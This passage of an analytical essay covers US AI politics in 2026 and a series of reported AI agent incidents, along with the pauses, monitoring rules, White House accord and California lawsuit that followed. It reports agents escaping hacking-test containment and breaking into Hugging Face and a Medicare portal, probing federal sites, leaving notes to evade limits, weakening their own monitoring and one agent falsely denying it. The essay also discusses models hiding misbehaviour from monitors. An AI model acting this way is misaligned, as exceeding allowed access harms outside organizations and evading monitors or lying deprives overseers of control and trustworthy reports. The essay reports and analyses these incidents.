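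Leicht thinks public pressure works well for blocking things, such as the moratorium on state AI laws, because opponents of a bill don't have to agree on an alternative. He also thinks large-scale redistribution to workers who lose their jobs would be impossible without it. But he wants to keep public attention away from subjects where an imprecise law could do more harm than no law, including the safety of the most advanced models. A crude limit on releases, for example, might lead developers to use their strongest models only inside the company, where the public would have less influence over them.

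Supporters of regulation reply that companies will spend heavily to prevent strict rules. The record in California and New York supports this, since both states weakened their safety bills under industry pressure while few voters were paying attention. Culpepper's finding that business gets its way most easily on issues the public ignores also supports it.

Leicht calls the reply rational and directs much of his answer at the industry. He argues that companies that block every compromise push their critics to seek help from populists, who may eventually pass far worse rules. He also denies that safety advocates are as weak as the groups that once fought tobacco companies. In the New York primary, their side spent about twice as much as Leading the Future, which supports his point.

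Leicht's answer still depends on public pressure, because companies have a reason to compromise early only if they believe voters may soon demand something harsher. Leicht wants advocates to rely on that threat when they bargain without hastening it, but companies might stop fearing it if their critics never act on it. Advocates may need to win some public fights, as they did over the moratorium, for the quiet negotiations to produce much.

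Leicht admits he is troubled that his advice would delay the public's say. He answers that in a republic, elected representatives may try to solve a problem during their term, and voters can then judge what they did. He would give representatives until at least the next presidential election. His argument fairly describes how representative government handles most technical subjects, and few voters would want to settle the details of a safety test themselves.

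Leicht suggests that the industry and its critics could coordinate their political spending to keep candidates from raising certain AI issues. One weakness of this method is that voters cannot easily judge their representatives' record on a subject that donors have paid to keep out of the campaign. Delaying debate on these issues until 2028 would also give developers time to make decisions that voters could not reverse.

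The two networks' ads already came close to this approach by barely mentioning AI, but other groups and Democratic campaigns raised the subject anyway. The industry's spending even helped them, as Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) observed that it had made AI a more visible issue for voters, and Democrats attacked Buckhout in North Carolina for having an AI super PAC's support.

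## The AI agent incidents of 2026 and the slowdowns that followed

In the months before the midterms, leading AI developers admitted that their systems had broken into other organizations' computers. Aschenbrenner had predicted in 2023 that society would force developers to be careful as AI advanced, and these incidents are the closest test of that prediction so far. Developers slowed down, but only for weeks at a time. Public concern is one of several possible reasons for the slowdowns, and the order of events helps to distinguish between them.

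### The breach and the first pause

On July 9, the OpenAI agents that had escaped from a hacking test entered the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, according to Fortune (2026). Hugging Face disclosed the break-in a week later and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI came forward on July 21. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, as saying he strongly believed "there was no malicious intent".

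OpenAI immediately stopped research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. Staff then reviewed each kind of work before restarting it. The company described these steps on August 18 in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It also announced that for two weeks it had stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold while staff tested the safeguards on smaller runs.

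OpenAI had also slowed the release of a model called Astra. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company said on August 7 that it could not rule out that Astra had "critical" hacking abilities. OpenAI's safety rules required it to hold such a model back until it had suitable safeguards. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded that Astra did reach the critical level, meaning it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Astra was on the market by September 11.

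Anthropic had similar problems. On July 30 it reported three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real systems during hacking tests. An outside company had built the tests and mistakenly connected them to the internet. On August 4 AISI, the British government's testing institute, reported another incident from its own testing of Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that AISI had deliberately turned on internet access, which was its usual practice then but no longer is. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the scope of the test and took actions that affected real people and organizations.

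In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 31, 2026), Anthropic blamed the incidents partly on faulty test setups and partly on the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Better containment can stop a model from reaching the internet during a test, but it does not change how the model behaves once a customer gives it access.

### Calls for a slowdown and a second pause

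In early September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, left the industry and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026) reports that more than 1,000 AI workers also petitioned the US government. Siddiqui's *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (2026) reports that, around the same time, Altman told OpenAI's staff he was considering a voluntary pause coordinated with rival developers.

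On September 12, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, publicly called on the industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argued that spending more on safety was no longer enough, because AI had been improving drastically faster since about the summer and work to prevent harm needed time to catch up. He wrote that commercial incentives could worsen the risks by causing a "race to the bottom". He did not ask for a halt, and he expected progress to "still seem fast".

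Within days, President Trump rejected a slowdown, leaving it to the companies to decide whether to slow down. Later in the month he agreed with China's president, Xi Jinping, to share information on the dangers of AI, but told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was ahead of China.

On September 25, OpenAI disclosed that agents searching federal websites over the summer had gone beyond their instructions. In one case, agents took already public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere. Hours later, OpenAI announced that it had paused training of its latest models. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the company promised to resume only when confident in additional safeguards, and expected to have to "hit pause" again.

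The announcement made the pause look like a response to the incidents on federal websites, but OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, gives a different account. In that account, the pause ran from September 20 to October 1 and began after monitors caught a research model using a configuration error to get limited internet access (summarized in EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*, 2026). If these dates are right, OpenAI stopped training five days before it told the public about the federal website incidents.

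| Announced by OpenAI | What stopped | How long | What resumed | Rules that followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 7 | Work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements | Varied; much of it was still paused on August 18 | Training and testing, then release by September 11 | Strictest security for Astra; monitoring whenever it uses tools |
| August 18 | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | Two weeks | That training, but not yet the largest planned run | Monitoring of all such training and testing that involves tools, for models above a set capability |
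| September 25 | Training and evaluation of the most capable models | September 20 to October 1 | Both | No live internet access during training; safety reviews before staff use and before release |

The monitoring rules are the most expensive of these changes. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity and pass anything suspicious to other AI systems, which can alert staff. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. The company estimated that monitoring requires about 20% as much computing power as the monitored models use. It has also built a system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

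These rules matter more than the pauses, which together lasted about 25 days. By mid-November OpenAI had already moved on to GPT-6.2 Astra. In Quinnipiac's survey, 30% of respondents wanted a stop until somebody could evaluate the systems. The September pause resembled this, but OpenAI decided for itself when the systems were safe enough to continue.

OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on November 16 that four organizations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would assess its models and safeguards from inside the company. It had earlier proposed, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, that developers should have to document the safety of their most advanced reinforcement learning runs before continuing them. It acknowledged that the full version, a structured argument like those used in aviation, was still an aspiration.

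### The White House accord

On September 29, two days before OpenAI's pause ended, Trump met AI executives at the White House and announced a voluntary accord. Amodei signed it, along with Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, and Elon Musk, whose company xAI is now part of SpaceX.

Each company promised "robust internal controls", an independent external auditor to check whether they work, and a board committee to evaluate the auditors' reports. Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) reports four voluntary steps. The fourth seems to be protection against AI gaining unintended access to systems, which appears in The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). None of these steps requires a company to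 slow down, and Trump used the occasion to support building more data centers.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", which means a company can break it without a legal penalty. He planned to appoint someone to oversee it, along with a committee of about ten people. A moral promise also depends on the people who made it, and one of them, Huang, had left Nvidia by mid-November for unrelated reasons. The accord might still have some legal force if a company falsely tells customers it is complying, because the FTC can act against deceptive claims.

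The companies were already taking some of the promised steps or had promised them before. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, questioned putting "so much faith in self-policing" after the hacking incidents. His colleague Shri Narayanan was more positive and saw an attempt to balance regulation with freedom to innovate, including in safety research. The external audits could become valuable if Congress required them, and the accord states that it "may make sense" to turn its steps into law. Without such a law, the auditors send their reports to directors of the company they examined.

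### The October disclosures and California's lawsuit

More incidents became public after the accord. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on October 9, describes cases in which Claude exploited a basic software flaw, got around limits on its access to data or web pages, or submitted a sensitive form on a real website. Some of the sites belonged to federal, state or local agencies, and Anthropic briefed the White House. Anthropic called the real-world impact minimal and the cases much less severe than those it had reported over the summer. It also suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, a narrower step than OpenAI's pauses in training.

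By October 16, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Four days later, it described two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so, ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). Though few, these cases are especially worrying because OpenAI's new rules depend on monitoring more than on any other safeguard.

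California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16. He alleges that the company put growth ahead of safety and used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, which made the Hugging Face breach "entirely foreseeable". According to CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026), he also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation by answering subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and a few dozen redacted messages. The state wants a court to order stronger safeguards.

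Katz (2026) reports in *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* that Bonta counts more than 80 times OpenAI's agents escaped containment. Focal News' *California Sues OpenAI, Alleging 80+ Agent Escapes and Breaches at Government Agencies* (2026) adds that, by the state's count, the company had disclosed only 28 of them. These are allegations, and a prosecutor has reason to count broadly. OpenAI could argue that many of the escapes were too minor to announce.

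### What the polls recorded

A Reuters/Ipsos poll published on September 22 found that 73% of American adults worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm to society. About 55% thought slowing AI development would be good and 13% thought it would be bad, while the rest were unsure or did not answer. When people had to choose, 73% prioritized safe and responsible development and 23% prioritized keeping the United States in the lead, which was Trump's main reason for rejecting a slowdown.

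The share of respondents who thought AI was affecting society for the worse rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, the highest since Reuters/Ipsos first asked in March, according to International Business Times' *Americans Are Growing More Worried About AI* (2026). With a typical margin of error of 3 points in each poll, a rise this small could be due to chance.

The Economist and Quinnipiac each asked the same question before and after the breach, the Economist about pace and Quinnipiac about harm, and the answers to both changed no more than this. People's priorities changed more. The share who told Navigator that AI should be among the government's top five issues nearly doubled between August and October. The incidents seem to have persuaded few more people to distrust AI, but they may have made the issue more urgent for those who already did.

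### Why the companies slowed down

The timing suggests that public anger did not directly cause either of OpenAI's pauses in training. The company began the first before telling anybody, but if it had mainly wanted to calm people, it would have announced the pause at the start. By its own account, it began the second because of a security failure that the public did not know about. These dates come from OpenAI, which has reason to present its decisions as its own caution, so they are weaker evidence than an outsider's would be. The company could also have feared how people would react to another incident like the Hugging Face one.

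The accord is a clearer case of public influence. The Associated Press describes the White House meeting as an attempt to address Americans' fears about AI, and Trump had a reason to address them with the midterms five weeks away. He and the companies chose the response that restricted developers least.

Developers also had to consider proposed laws. Two days after OpenAI admitted responsibility for the breach, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act and cited the incident. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* explains that the bill would require large developers to be able to throttle their systems. OpenAI's 35-second halt is a similar but voluntary measure. But Congress was not close to passing any such bill, and the president opposed a crackdown, so federal regulation was a distant threat.

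Liability was a more immediate concern. After July, OpenAI could hardly tell a court that it hadn't foreseen its agents breaking into another company, so a repeat would have been harder to defend. Bonta's suit came too late to cause the pauses, but his investigation was a sign that he might sue.

Customers had their own reasons to worry about security. A bank, for example, needs to know that an AI agent working on its systems will respect limits. Yet there is little sign that customers were leaving OpenAI. In September it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month plan because demand for Astra was straining its computing capacity. Those subscribers are mostly individuals, and corporate buyers may have been more cautious. The shortage also gave OpenAI a self-interested reason to consider slowing down, because chips that are not training new models can serve paying customers, though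 nothing indicates that this was the deciding reason.

The people who build AI had the most direct influence. Researchers can see failures before the public does, and companies compete hard to hire them, so losing one hurts a company more than losing a subscriber. Altman raised the idea of a joint pause at a staff meeting after resignations and warnings from researchers. His chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had called for "extreme caution" about AI that could improve itself. OpenAI repeated that warning when it proposed international standards for deciding when development should slow or stop. Amodei's essay committed him to more than a reassuring statement would have, since rivals and investors could use it against him.

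Most likely, security failures triggered the pauses, and executives took those failures seriously because of alarm inside the companies and the expected consequences of another incident. Public concern contributed by making those consequences worse. It also explains why a breach that did little lasting damage to Hugging Face became a national issue.

The breach also gave even developers that cared only about profit a reason to spend on safety. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer spends $1 billion a year on computing that needs monitoring. At OpenAI's estimate of 20%, monitoring costs $200 million. If a serious incident would cost the company $2 billion, monitoring pays for itself once it cuts the yearly chance of one by ten percentage points. Before July, an executive could believe that the chance was too low to justify the expense, but the breach made that much harder to believe.

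This commercial incentive weakens as safeguards reduce the number of visible incidents. Those incidents worry executives, customers and legislators, and that worry leads companies to spend on safeguards. With fewer incidents, companies could spend only enough to stay out of the news, even if more serious dangers are growing. A model that can hide its misbehavior from monitors would cause no visible incidents until it did something the company could not contain. Aschenbrenner's critics had likewise doubted that the market would pay for work on problems nobody can see.

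Competition also limits voluntary slowdowns. Altman and Amodei both wanted other companies to slow down with them because, as in the first worked example, a developer that waits alone loses customers to a rival. No joint pause followed. OpenAI paused alone, for short periods, mostly to fix particular security faults. A company can justify little more restraint than this to its investors without an agreement that binds its competitors.

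### How long the public waited

Public opinion can punish only what people know about, and they learned of several incidents months late.

| Incident | When it happened | When it came out |
|---|---|---|
| An early Claude Opus 4.6 gained unauthorized access to a real system | January 2026 | September 9 |
| OpenAI's agents left notes for one another to get around limits during training | May | Early August |
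| An OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal | June | September, when the Australian government learned of it |
| OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face | July 9 | July 16; OpenAI took responsibility on July 21 |

The Medicare case involved the Australian government's own health insurance system, yet the government still had to wait about three months. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). During the wait, OpenAI had prepared a much stronger model for release, so any public pressure over the breach came too late to affect that model's training.

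Some delays were due to ignorance rather than secrecy. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company first searched about 141,000 test records but missed the January case because it did not realize that some other tests had also had internet access. It found the case in August while collecting records for METR, an outside evaluator. It then searched about 481 million records and used Claude to review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, but found nothing else as serious. A law requiring prompt reporting would not have helped in January, because Anthropic did not yet know about the case, so regulators would also have to require developers to look for incidents.

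The Hugging Face breach came out fastest because the victim noticed it and went public before knowing who was responsible. AISI published the results of its own tests, so the public did not have to rely on Anthropic for that incident either. Outsiders can bring incidents to light sooner, but only the ones they can detect. Pandey notes that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents in the fall. Most were presumably trivial, but the companies themselves judged which ones were.

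Americans voted on November 3 with incomplete information. If Bonta's count is right, at least 52 of OpenAI's escapes were still undisclosed when he sued 13 days later. Learning about them might have changed how people ranked AI against other issues, or people might not have been interested. Under the procedure OpenAI described in November, employees can suggest making an incident public, and the company's own Safety Advisory Group settles any disagreement.
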